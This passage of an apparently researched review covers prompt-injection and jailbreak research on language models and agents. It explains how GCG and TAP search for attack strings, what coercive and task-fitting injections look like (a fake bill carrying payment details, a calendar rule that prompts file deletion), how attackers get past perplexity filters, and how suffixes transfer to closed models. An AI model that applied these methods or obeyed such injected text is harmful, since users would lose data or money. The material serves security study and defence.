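All 13 models in the published results date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since replaced many of them. Gray Swan held another competition in the first quarter of 2026, with 28 new scenarios in which the attacker tried to cause irreversible harm, such as deleted data or an unwanted payment. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the organisers chose 1,130 attacks that worked on several models and made them into a new benchmark. Anthropic now reports results on this benchmark instead of ART because recent Claude models almost never failed on ART.

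In July 2026, Anthropic published the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts against newer models, all tested with thinking on.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
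| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attack attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include safeguards that would have favoured its competitors. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) takes the figures as a sign that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases, although he thinks preventing prompt injection in general is impossible.

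The improvement is probably real, but a benchmark like this makes new models look more resistant than they are. Participants wrote the attacks for models available in early 2026, and nobody adapted them to Opus 5. In the first Arena, attacks rarely worked on a more resistant model than the one they were developed against, but participants who targeted Opus 4.5 directly still found 44 that succeeded. After that competition, Gray Swan also gave developers the attacks on their own models, and training on these attacks will make a model more resistant to similar ones. Anthropic itself warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

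Live attacks on current models avoid part of this problem. For the release of Sonnet 5 in June 2026, Gray Swan ran a one-week bug bounty in which experts attacked several unnamed models in 11 new scenarios. Each person could score only once per scenario and model, which limited the effect of reusing one successful attack. Anthropic reports that the attack success rate was 0.19% for both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, compared with 1.41% for Sonnet 4.6, 3.08% for GPT-5.5 and 6.66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The highest rate for any model was 14.29%. Between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, the rate fell most in coding, from 3.3% to 0.1%.

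These rates come from people who were attacking the models directly, so they are better evidence of progress than the benchmark. But a week is a short time, and the scenarios and rules differ from those of the first Arena, so the 0.19% can't be compared directly with the 0.5% for Opus 4.5. When Anthropic published the benchmark results for Opus 5 in July, it was still setting up the bug bounty for that model.

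## Gradient search and language search compared on agents

The competitions relied on hundreds of people trying different wordings, but software can search for attacks instead. A gradient search follows a model's gradients, and a language search has one language model write and revise the attacks, as Li and colleagues did with tool descriptions.

Researchers developed both gradient search and language search for jailbreaks. Agents are harder to attack this way because the text must trigger a particular tool call with the right arguments. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapted one well-known method of each kind to agents. On a small open model, the language search succeeded almost twice as often as the gradient search, without using the model's weights.

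### How GCG builds a string

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG to make chatbots answer harmful requests. GCG adds a string of tokens after the request and keeps changing it until the model is likely to begin its reply with agreement, such as "Sure" followed by a restatement of the request. GCG targets only the opening of the reply because a model that has started to comply usually continues. The target includes the restatement because a string that only had to produce "Sure" could do so by changing the request to a harmless one, such as a request for a joke.

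The search needs a number to reduce, called the loss. If x is everything in the context, including the attack string, and y₁ to y_H are the tokens of the target reply, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives that reply:

L(x) = −log p(y₁, …, y_H | x) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The loss is zero if the model is certain to give the target reply, and it rises as that reply becomes less likely. A loss of 6 means a probability of about 0.25%.

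Software cannot test every string. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, and two million ways to change just one token of a given string. GCG uses gradients to decide which changes to test. It represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, where the chosen token's entry is 1 and the others are 0. The model's calculations also work with fractions in that list, so software can compute how the loss would respond if a little of the weight moved to another token. A single calculation gives such an estimate for every possible replacement at every position. GCG then repeats four steps:

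1. For each position in the string, shortlist the replacements with the best estimates. Zou and colleagues shortlisted 256 per position.
2. Draw a random batch of swaps from the shortlists, each changing one token. They drew 512.
3. Run the model on each changed string and calculate its actual loss.
4. Keep the string with the lowest loss in the batch and start again from it. They did this 500 times.

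Here is one step with invented numbers. The string has three tokens and a loss of 6.0, and the batch has three swaps.

| Swap | Loss the gradient predicts | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| New first token | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| New second token | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| New third token | 5.1 | 4.6 |

GCG keeps the new third token, which raises the probability of the target reply from about 0.25% to 1%. If later steps bring the loss down to 0.7, the probability reaches about 50%. The swap predicted to work best turned out worst, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while a swap replaces the whole token. Testing the batch corrects such errors as long as the batch contains some good swaps.

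GCG made the small open model Vicuna-7B produce an exact harmful string in 88% of cases. AutoPrompt, an older method that considers one position per step, succeeded in 25%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded in 57% of cases and AutoPrompt in 3%. All the methods in this comparison used gradients, so the results could not show how much the gradients contributed.

### How TAP revises a sentence

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) describes TAP, a method for attackers with black-box access. TAP uses an attacker model to write prompts and an evaluator model to judge them. In each round, the attacker model writes several variations of the current prompts, which form the branches of a tree, and the evaluator discards those that seem unlikely to work. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores its answers. If no prompt succeeds, the highest-scoring ones go into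 the next round.

Branching contributed most to TAP's success. TAP jailbroke GPT-4 Turbo for 84% of harmful requests, but only 48% when the attacker wrote a single variation per round. Without pruning, TAP succeeded nearly as often but sent the target almost twice as many prompts. Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded for 90% of requests, with an average of 28.8 prompts per request. The best earlier method succeeded for 60%, with an average of 37.7.

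Each attempt gives TAP more information than it gives GCG. GCG gets one number per string, whereas TAP's attacker can read the target's reply. If an agent responds to an attack by asking for a missing account number, the attacker can include one in the next version.

### The test on agents

Hofer and colleagues ran both methods in *AgentDojo* (2024), a simulated environment that Debenedetti and Tramèr had helped to build. AgentDojo gives an agent working tools in four settings: an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal and puts the attacker's text where outside content would normally appear, such as the body of an email. After the agent finishes, a program checks whether the harmful action took place, so an agent that only promises to send money doesn't count as a success for the attacker.

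The researchers chose five user tasks and four attacker goals in each setting, for a total of 80 pairs. GCG placed 15 adjustable tokens before a plain statement of the attacker's goal and 15 after it. It ran for 800 steps with 256 candidates each, or about 205,000 strings per run. TAP used GPT-5 as the attacker and the smaller GPT-5-mini as the evaluator. It started from three prompts, generated three variations of each prompt per round, kept at most eight, and ran for at most five rounds, so a full search tested only about a hundred texts.

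Each method had a single-task version, which tailored a text to one pair, and a universal version, which searched for wording that would work when placed around any goal. The universal version used 18 training pairs from every setting except travel. The researchers ran each search four times and tried each resulting text six times.

| Method | ASR on Qwen3-4B | ASR on GPT-5 | Hours per search |
|---|---|---|---|
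| GCG, single-task | 23.0% | under 1% | 1.5 |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | under 1% | 21.9 |
| TAP, single-task | 44.6% | 4.5% | 0.6 |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% | 2.4 |

The direct comparison between GCG and TAP rests on one small model, Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. GPT-5's weights are secret, so its GCG figures come from strings built on open models and can't be compared with its TAP figures on equal terms. The researchers could not run TAP against Gemma3-4B because they lacked a suitable chat template. Gemma3-4B resisted GCG better than Qwen3-4B did, but it was also worse at the users' tasks.

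Some of these attacks needed no search. On Qwen3-4B, simply stating the attacker's goal succeeded about 25% of the time in Slack and 20% in the bank, but almost never in the other two settings. The average across the four settings was about 11%, which GCG roughly doubled and TAP quadrupled. TAP did best in Slack, at about 67%. In the office workspace, the universal version of GCG did at least as well as TAP.

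The low success rates on GPT-5 understate the risk from an attacker who can try again. Across four runs, universal TAP succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs, and single-task TAP on about 14%. Dividing the success rates by these shares suggests that, on the pairs where each method ever succeeded, a universal text worked about 16% of the time and a tailored one about 32%. Universal TAP never worked on GPT-5 in the travel setting, which was missing from its training, but it succeeded at least once on 40% of the other 60 pairs. On Qwen3-4B, it did almost as well in the travel setting as elsewhere.

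TAP was faster, and the difference grew for universal texts because GCG had to process all 18 training pairs. The 21.9-hour universal GCG search can still save time overall, since running GCG once for each of the 80 pairs would take about 120 hours. These figures measure waiting time rather than total computation. GCG ran on a single Nvidia H200 processor, while TAP also used OpenAI's computers to run its attacker and evaluator.

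TAP's advantage also depended on a strong attacker model. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, single-task TAP still reached 36.6% on Qwen3-4B, but universal TAP fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, less than half the rate of universal GCG. Attacker models also sometimes refused to help, and a few texts included a warning to the target that they were malicious. In early tests with GPT-5-mini, about 47% of unsuccessful searches ended with an empty text or a refusal. The researchers cut this share to about 23% by describing the task as a security test and giving refusals the lowest score.

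The evaluator also made many mistakes. It judged only the agent's first response and gave high scores when the agent appeared to intend to comply. It never missed an attack that worked, but of the attacks it labeled successful, only 52.3% on Qwen3-4B and 29.4% on GPT-5 actually worked. Its overall accuracy on Qwen3-4B was 53.1%, which implies that it labeled about 98% of the attacks in this check successful. The search stops once the evaluator labels an attack successful, so it must often have stopped at a text that didn't work. A better evaluator could therefore make TAP more effective than these results suggest.

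Newer language searches have improved on older ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) compared its search with four earlier black-box attacks, each with the same number of trial runs on the target. Against agents without a defence, AutoDojo's search succeeded 52.4% of the time, compared with 23.1% for the best earlier attack. Two of the earlier attacks supplied its starting texts, so they account for part of its success.

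### Why gradients added so little

Hofer and colleagues repeated GCG, except that they drew the swaps at random instead of from the gradient's shortlists. They still kept the string with the lowest loss. On Qwen3-4B in Slack and the office workspace, random swaps succeeded about 33% of the time and gradient-guided ones about 25%.

Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, had already made a similar comparison on a simpler task. They gave both versions the same starting strings, 500 steps and 512 candidates per step, and repeated this up to five times on 50 examples. In single runs, either version could do much better than the other, but the average difference was close to zero. Together, the two experiments are stronger evidence that gradients make little difference to GCG's success on these tasks than that random swaps are superior.

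One reason is that the gradient estimates the effect of a tiny change, but GCG replaces a whole token, as in the invented example above. *TAO-Attack* (2026) describes another problem with how GCG ranks replacements. The predicted improvement grows with the distance between the old and new tokens in the model's internal representation. A distant token can therefore rank above a nearer one that lies in a better direction, even though the prediction is least reliable at long distances.

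Random search is still guided by the loss, which it measures for every candidate. Unoptimised strings of random characters did much worse than GCG. The useful part of GCG seems to be testing many swaps, which requires the model's token probabilities but not its gradients. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) found effective jailbreaks with those probabilities alone, though the method needs many queries. An attacker who receives only text from a commercial service cannot calculate the loss directly.

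Agents also make it harder to choose a target reply. The exact tool call is a difficult target because it is a long sequence with strict punctuation, and one wrong character can make it useless. Hofer and colleagues instead had a language model turn the attacker's goal into a sentence of agreement, such as a promise to delete the files, and used that as the target. In a smaller test, this raised GCG's success rate from about 5% to 13%. After agreeing, though, an agent still has to make a correct tool call, whereas a chatbot can just go on to write the harmful text.

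Another difficulty was that GCG searches over tokens, but an attacker plants text, which the agent's software splits into tokens again. If the search puts the tokens "to" and "day" next to each other, the software may read them as the single token "today", and the model receives a different sequence from the one GCG tested. The researchers therefore rejected every candidate whose tokens changed when converted to text and back. They also allowed only ordinary printable characters, so that the string would survive in the data formats that tools use. These rules exclude strings that might have had a lower loss. TAP avoids the token mismatch because it tests its candidates as text.

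GCG's success rate also depended on where the adjustable tokens were relative to the attacker's goal. With 30 of them in the office workspace, it succeeded about 14% of the time with half on each side of the goal and 8% with all of them before it. The rate was 3% with all of them after the goal, the arrangement known in the jailbreak literature as an adversarial suffix.

According to Hofer and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also tested several kinds of attack on AgentDojo, including gradient search and reinforcement learning, and found that gradient search was the least effective.

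### Commands and paperwork

Hofer and colleagues read the texts that TAP produced and sorted them into two classes. One class, coercive texts, is meant to override the user's task. These texts are presented as an urgent alert from an administrator, a notice that the tool's output has ended, or metadata that the software has to execute. Against Qwen3-4B, a generic coercive text often worked in the first round of the search, after one or two attempts. Like the simulation template in the Arena, such a text can be used for any goal, which may explain why universal texts transferred to the travel setting.

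GPT-5 mostly ignored coercive texts and continued with the user's task. The texts that worked on it, which the researchers call exploitative, fit the task the agent was already doing. When a user asked the agent to deal with a bill, the attacker's text looked like part of the bill and gave payment details, along with a bank limit that explained why the payment had to go out in parts. GPT-5 remarked that the account number looked unusual and asked for confirmation, but still used the details in its plan. When a user wanted a calendar entry, the text described a rule that locked the calendar until someone deleted a certain file, so deleting the file looked like a step towards the user's goal.

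The disclosed attacks on products used similar disguises. Hofer and colleagues give examples of their two classes but no counts, so the share of GPT-5's failures due to each is unknown. Coercive text can still work, since fake markers worked comparatively well on GPT models in the Arena.

GPT-5 often defeated an attack by asking the user for more details, even though many injected texts included an instruction to assume sensible defaults and ask nothing. This protects a user who reads the question and notices something odd. It would help less with an agent that runs overnight or has instructions to proceed without asking.

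A filter that looks for override phrases would miss a false payment instruction in a bill. Detecting the fraud would require information from outside the text, such as the supplier's usual account number.

### Filters for improbable text

GCG's strings have a weakness that TAP's sentences lack, which is that they look like no ordinary text. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure this. For a text of n tokens t₁ to tₙ, the perplexity is

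PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 100 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely ones. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports a perplexity of 18,204 for one GCG suffix. *AutoDAN* (2023) gives a median of 126 for normal user prompts. Different models produced these figures, so only the large gap between them is meaningful.

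A filter that scores the perplexity of a whole document can miss a short attack string. If an email has 970 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20 and a 30-token attack string with a perplexity of 18,000, the perplexity of the whole email is only about 25. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) therefore tests its attack against a filter that calculates perplexity in a sliding window and blocks the text if any window exceeds a limit.

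That limit is hard to set for agents. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which tested a perplexity filter on retrieved emails, warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. Coding agents read mostly this kind of text, so a strict limit would block much of their work, while a loose one would let some attacks through.

An attacker who knows about the filter can also add perplexity to the loss to steer the search towards more natural strings. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) found that such strings almost always passed the simple filter but passed the windowed one less reliably. GCG had trouble lowering perplexity while keeping the attack effective, and its success rate dropped. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), a filter perfectly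 separated ordinary attack strings from natural prompts, but new strings optimised against it had lower perplexity than the natural prompts.

Gradient search can also produce readable text. AutoDAN's suffixes had a perplexity of 12, far below that of normal prompts. A perplexity filter would have had to block more than 90% of harmless prompts to bring AutoDAN's success rate under 60%. Such a filter stops attackers who reuse GCG as published, but not those who choose a method to get past it. Language searches like TAP need no changes to pass it.

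### Gradient attacks with full access to the weights

The comparison by Hofer and colleagues used GCG, a gradient method from 2023, with one small source model and a single budget of 800 steps. They attribute GCG's poor results to unstable optimisation within a reasonable budget. The comparison does not show how GCG would do with more computation or a better loss. Other experiments suggest that a better loss can help a lot, at least on simpler tasks.

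Pandya and colleagues attacked two defences, StruQ and SecAlign, that train a model to ignore instructions in the part of its input marked as data. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, described earlier, follows the same principle. SecAlign's developers had reported that GCG almost never succeeded against it. Pandya and colleagues thought that GCG's loss guided the search poorly, and used a different loss for most of the attack.

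Their method, ASTRA, uses the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. A model contains many components called attention heads, each with its own weights. If all the attention fell on the attacker's instruction, the model would have no competing instruction to follow, so the new loss for each head is 1 minus the share of attention on that instruction. Some heads affect the reply much more than others, so ASTRA uses gradients to measure each head's influence on the target reply, drops the least influential 75%, and weights the rest by influence. It minimizes this loss for 350 steps and then GCG's usual loss for 150.

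The attacker tried to make the model begin its answer with the word "Hacked". The table shows the success rates against two models trained with SecAlign.

| Adjustable tokens (before + after the instruction) | Llama-3-8B: GCG | Llama-3-8B: ASTRA | Mistral-7B: GCG | Mistral-7B: ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 5 + 20 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 10 + 20 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
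| 15 + 20 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

StruQ was weaker. GCG alone broke it in 28 of 40 examples on Mistral and 23 of 40 on Llama-3. ASTRA then broke it in 10 of the remaining 12 on Mistral and 8 of the remaining 17 on Llama-3.

Pandya and colleagues conclude that a longer string helps the attacker, and that tests of a defence should report how the success rate changes with length. This is sensible because an attacker who controls an email can make it as long as they like. But in the experiment, each increase in length also added tokens before the instruction. The largest rise in success rate on Llama-3, from 20% to 57.5%, came with the first five of these tokens. Hofer and colleagues kept the number of tokens fixed, and their results suggest that placement explains part of this rise.

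The experiment used only 40 examples, the ones from an initial 50 that fit on the available hardware, so each accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The attacker knew the weights and the entire prompt, which Pandya and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. ASTRA also took about twice as long as GCG and needed much more memory for long contexts, which agents usually have.

*Claudini* (2026) improved the search algorithm instead of the loss. Its researchers gave AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, a library of more than 30 published attack methods and had them write and test new ones with a fixed amount of computation. The agents developed these algorithms on three models of about seven billion parameters, where the task was to make the model output random tokens. The best algorithm was then used to attack Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model trained to resist injection, and succeeded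 on all 50 test instructions. The best earlier method, after automatic tuning, reached 82%. The search used the larger model's own weights, so only the algorithm had to transfer, not the attack strings. Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning known techniques, so the original GCG is a poor guide to what gradient search can achieve.

Both experiments targeted a single word in a single reply. This suits gradient search because producing that word is the whole goal and the loss measures its probability directly. An agent has to choose a tool, fill in the arguments and sometimes take several steps, and neither *Claudini* nor Pandya and colleagues tested that. Their results are a problem for a company that publishes its model's weights and relies on training to keep instructions and data apart. They are less useful to someone attacking a commercial agent, who cannot compute these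 gradients on the agent's model.

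## Whether suffixes built on open models work on closed ones

An attacker who can't compute gradients on a commercial model can compute them on an open one and hope the resulting string also works on the commercial one. If this transfer were reliable, keeping a model's weights secret would offer little protection against gradient search. Attackers could also prepare their strings without sending the company any queries it might notice.

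### The 2023 result

Zou and colleagues, who introduced GCG in 2023, designed their suffixes to transfer. They searched for one suffix that worked for 25 harmful requests on several open models at once. If Lₘ(rⱼ, s) is the loss on model m for request j followed by suffix s, the search reduces the sum

L(s) = Σₘ Σⱼ Lₘ(rⱼ, s)

A token swap that helps with one request but hurts with most others raises the summed loss across requests, so the search rejects it. The search began with one request and added another only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. This gave better results than starting with all 25 requests.

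The researchers made two suffixes using Vicuna models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and a third using those models and two Guanaco models. They tested the suffixes on commercial models with 388 new requests.

| What the model received | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With the better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
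| With the Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The fourth suffix was the other three joined together. PaLM 2 also had eight attempts at each prompt, so a success in the last row could mean that only one of as many as 32 answers was harmful.

The paper's headline figures count an attack as successful if any suffix works, and they are inconsistent. The introduction gives "up to 84%" for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together, while a later passage gives 87.9% and 53.6%, respectively. Quoting 84% for GPT-4 alone would nearly double the rate in the paper's table. Still, a single suffix built on small open models raised the success rate on GPT-4 from 8% to about a third, a surprising result at the time, though nearly all attacks on Claude 2 failed.

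Success on the closed models rose during the first half of a 500-step search and then declined. Zou and colleagues suspect that the suffix had begun to fit peculiarities of the open models it was built on. The loss on those open models did not get worse, so an attacker who never queries the target can't tell when to stop searching.

Some of the successes depended on ordinary language as well as suffixes. One of the researchers spent at most 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, for instance by asking for a tutorial instead of instructions. Nearly all of the reworded requests then succeeded when combined with a suffix. To get the example of harmful output from Claude 2, the researchers first had to use a word game that replaced the key terms of the request with other words.

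### Attempts to repeat it

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, built new suffixes on the same kinds of Vicuna and Guanaco models and tested them on 13 open models. They made three suffixes for each set of source models, so the result would not depend on one lucky search. They subtracted the success rate without a suffix from the rate with one, and used a classifier to judge whether the answers were harmful. The earlier work had searched the answers for particular strings, a method they consider unreliable.

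The suffixes worked on some models, such as MPT-7B-Chat, but not on others. They did worst on models whose developers had used preference training, which rewards a model for the answers that people or another model prefer. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, they didn't raise the rate of harmful answers on average. Suffixes built on Llama-2-7B-Chat didn't work on the 13-billion-parameter version, or vice versa. Even on the larger version itself, suffixes built on it raised the rate by only 4 percentage points.

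Models that had learned safety only by imitating good answers, such as Vicuna, were much easier to attack. They refused most harmful requests in ordinary tests, but GCG found working suffixes for them in fewer steps. However, preference training can't fully explain the difference, since OpenAI had used it on GPT-3.5, and Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to that model. They saw little transfer to GPT-4 but draw no firm conclusion because OpenAI may have patched its models or added filters. Zou and colleagues had shared their preliminary results with OpenAI and three other developers before publishing.

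The two papers are compatible. Meade and colleagues found that most searches don't produce a suffix that works on most other models, but they don't claim that no suffix transfers. An attacker may need only one, and many searches can fail as long as the attacker can recognise the one that succeeds. Without access to the target, the attacker can only test a suffix on other open models, and given these results, that is a poor guide to whether it will work on the target.

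### From a small open agent to larger ones

Hofer and colleagues tested whether attacks on agents transfer between models by trying strings that GCG had found on Qwen3-4B on seven other models. They selected 20 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal for which the search had found a working string. For each pair, they ran four strings six times each, for a total of 480 runs per target model for each version of GCG.

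| Target | Strings for one task | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B with thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5 | under 2% | under 2% |
| GPT-5-mini | under 2% | under 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The success rates on the source models are higher than the 23–24% in the main experiment because the researchers left out pairs on which GCG had failed. The rates for the other models therefore cover only strings that had already worked on at least one model. Even so, each string type succeeded in fewer than ten of its 480 runs on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

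Transfer within the Qwen family looks strong, but some of it may not come from the optimised tokens. Each string also contains the attacker's goal in plain words, and on Qwen3-4B those words alone succeeded in about 11% of runs across all 80 pairs. Without the same baseline for the larger Qwen models, it is hard to know how much the tokens added.

The family result also differs from what Meade and colleagues found for Llama 2. One likely reason is that their suffixes hardly worked on Llama 2 itself, so there was little to transfer. A company that publishes small models and sells larger ones from the same family may be helping attackers build suffixes that work on the larger ones, though all the Qwen models in this test were open.

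Hofer and colleagues optimised their strings on a single model, and they acknowledge that strings optimised on several might transfer better. The 2023 suffixes were optimised on two or four models. Adding the Guanaco models to the Vicuna models raised the attack success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, but slightly lowered it on GPT-4.

### Methods that report stronger transfer

GCG's suffixes often fail in a particular way. The model begins with agreement and then refuses after all, or writes something harmless under a harmful heading. *TAO-Attack* changes the loss to prevent this. While the search is still trying to get the agreeing opening, it minimises

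L₁(s) = −log p(agreement | request, s) + α log p(refusal | request, s, agreement)

The first term is GCG's usual loss. The second, weighted by α = 0.2, lowers the loss when the model is unlikely to refuse after agreeing. Once the model produces the opening, the search replaces the refusal in the formula with whatever the model wrote next. This pushes the model away from answers that only look harmful.

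A single suffix built this way on Vicuna-7B succeeded on GPT-3.5 Turbo for 82% of requests, with one try each, compared with 30% for a GCG suffix built on the same model. The improvement nearly disappeared on newer models, where the suffix succeeded for 8% of requests on GPT-4 Turbo (0% for GCG), 6% on Gemini 1.5 Flash (4% for GCG) and 4% on Gemini 2 Flash (0% for GCG). The test also included the 25 requests used to build the suffix, which probably raised the rates for all the methods.

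In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) trained a small neural network on 1,686 successful suffixes that GCG had found on small Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. The network generates similar suffixes, which an attacker can add to any request without further optimisation. It generates 100 suffixes in about 0.04 seconds, whereas GCG needs about six minutes to optimise one.

With 100 generated suffixes per request, SALSA succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% of requests to GPT-4o. With the same number of tries, an earlier suffix generator, AmpleGCG-Plus, succeeded on 1% of requests to GPT-4o when trained on suffixes from Llama 2, and 22% when trained on suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco as well. Rajput and Subramanyam conclude that a generator trained on suffixes from several model families learns patterns that work on more models. The AmpleGCG-Plus result supports this,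 but they did not test different mixtures, and about three quarters of their own suffixes came from one model. Other differences between SALSA and AmpleGCG-Plus could explain part of the gap in their success rates.

Searching for suffixes without gradients could make it easier to combine model families. A gradient has one entry for every token in a model's vocabulary, so an attacker can't simply add the gradients of models that split text differently. For this reason, Meade and colleagues could not combine Gemma or Starling with Llama 2. A gradient-free search can score the same text on any model whose token probabilities are available. Hofer and colleagues report that one such method, RAILS, from *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, produces jailbreaks that transfer to closed models with different tokenisers.

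The claim most relevant to agents is about AutoInject (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write prompt-injection suffixes. Hofer and colleagues, who include Tramèr, report that it achieved high success rates on AgentDojo against several frontier models. If so, their own result reflects a limit of GCG strings from one small model, not of suffixes in general. If AutoInject's reward comes from a commercial model's responses, it is making a black-box attack on that model, and only success against models it never queried would count as transfer.

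### What a hundred tries do to a success rate

In SALSA's success rates, a request counts as successful if any of its 100 suffixes works. Rajput and Subramanyam tested how much this matters by varying the number of suffixes on an open model, Llama-2-13B-Chat. The last column below shows what the success rate after N tries would be if each try had an independent 5% chance of success (1 − 0.95ᴺ).

| Suffixes per request | Measured ASR | Expected from independent tries at 5% |
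|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The same generator therefore has a success rate of 5% or 96%, depending on the number of tries. The measured rates are fairly close to those the formula predicts, so most of the increase comes from repetition. They fall a little short at 50 and 100 tries, probably because some requests are harder than others.

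For GPT-4o, a 45% success rate over 100 tries would correspond to about 0.6% per try if all requests were equally hard and the tries were independent. The true average could be higher if a few requests succeeded easily and most never did, but it cannot be below 0.45%. Under the same assumptions, the 99% rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo would correspond to about 4.5% per try. *TAO-Attack* reached 82% on that model with one try, so its suffix may be far more reliable than SALSA's despite the lower reported rate. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different requests and judges.

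Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a classifier wrongly labels one harmless answer in 200 as harmful, it has about a 39% chance of making at least one such mistake over 100 harmless answers, and each mistake would count as a successful attack. Rajput and Subramanyam used a language model as the judge and had four researchers rate some of the answers it had marked as successes on the open model Mistral-7B. SALSA's answers averaged 4.26 out of 5 for harmfulness, and those of AmpleGCG-Plus averaged 3.79. This suggests that most of SALSA's successes on Mistral-7B were real. It doesn't show the same for GPT-4o, where successes are much rarer and false ones would make up a larger share.

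A person trying to jailbreak a chatbot can read each answer and try again, at least until the provider notices the same forbidden request with 100 different suffixes. Someone attacking an agent has to plant each string where the agent will read it and often can't see whether it worked. The success rate for a single try is therefore more informative about attacks on agents.

### The results side by side

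The table below shows the year in which each target's developer released it. All the rates are for closed models.

| Test | Source models | Target | Task | Tries per request | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Vicuna | GPT-4 (2023) | Jailbreak | 1, better of two suffixes | 34.5% |
| Zou and colleagues | Vicuna, Guanaco | GPT-4 (2023) | Jailbreak | Up to 4 | 46.9% |
| Zou and colleagues | Vicuna, Guanaco | Claude 2 (2023) | Jailbreak | Up to 4 | 2.1% |
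| *TAO-Attack* | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | Jailbreak | 1 | 82% |
| *TAO-Attack* | Vicuna | GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | Jailbreak | 1 | 8% |
| *TAO-Attack* | Vicuna | Gemini 2 Flash (2024) | Jailbreak | 1 | 4% |
| Rajput and Subramanyam | Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | Jailbreak | 100 | 99% |
| Rajput and Subramanyam | Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o (2024) | Jailbreak | 100 | 45% |
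| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 (2025) | Agent | 1 | Under 2% |
| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Agent | 1 | Under 2% |
| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | Agent | 1 | Up to 7.7% |

The high success rates in the table come from GPT-3.5, the original GPT-4, or counting many tries. No rate in the table exceeds 8% for a single try on a later model.

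Newer models seem harder to attack this way, but the table can't show how much of the decline is due to the models, because only the tests on the 2025 models used agents, where the attack has to achieve more. The best evidence that the models themselves changed comes from GCG jailbreaks. A suffix built on Vicuna succeeded about a third of the time on GPT-4 in 2023, while *TAO-Attack* measured 0% for GCG on GPT-4 Turbo. The two papers reported similar GCG rates on GPT-3.5 (34.3% and 30%), so a stricter judge is unlikely to explain the whole drop on GPT-4.

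None of these tests covers a model released in 2026. I expect suffixes built on old open models to work less often on 2026 models, but a search on several recent open models could find suffixes that work more often than any of these results suggest.

### Why a suffix might work on a second model

Any transfer is surprising, because a GCG suffix is a string of fragments optimized for its effect on one set of weights. Another model has different weights and may even split the string into different tokens.

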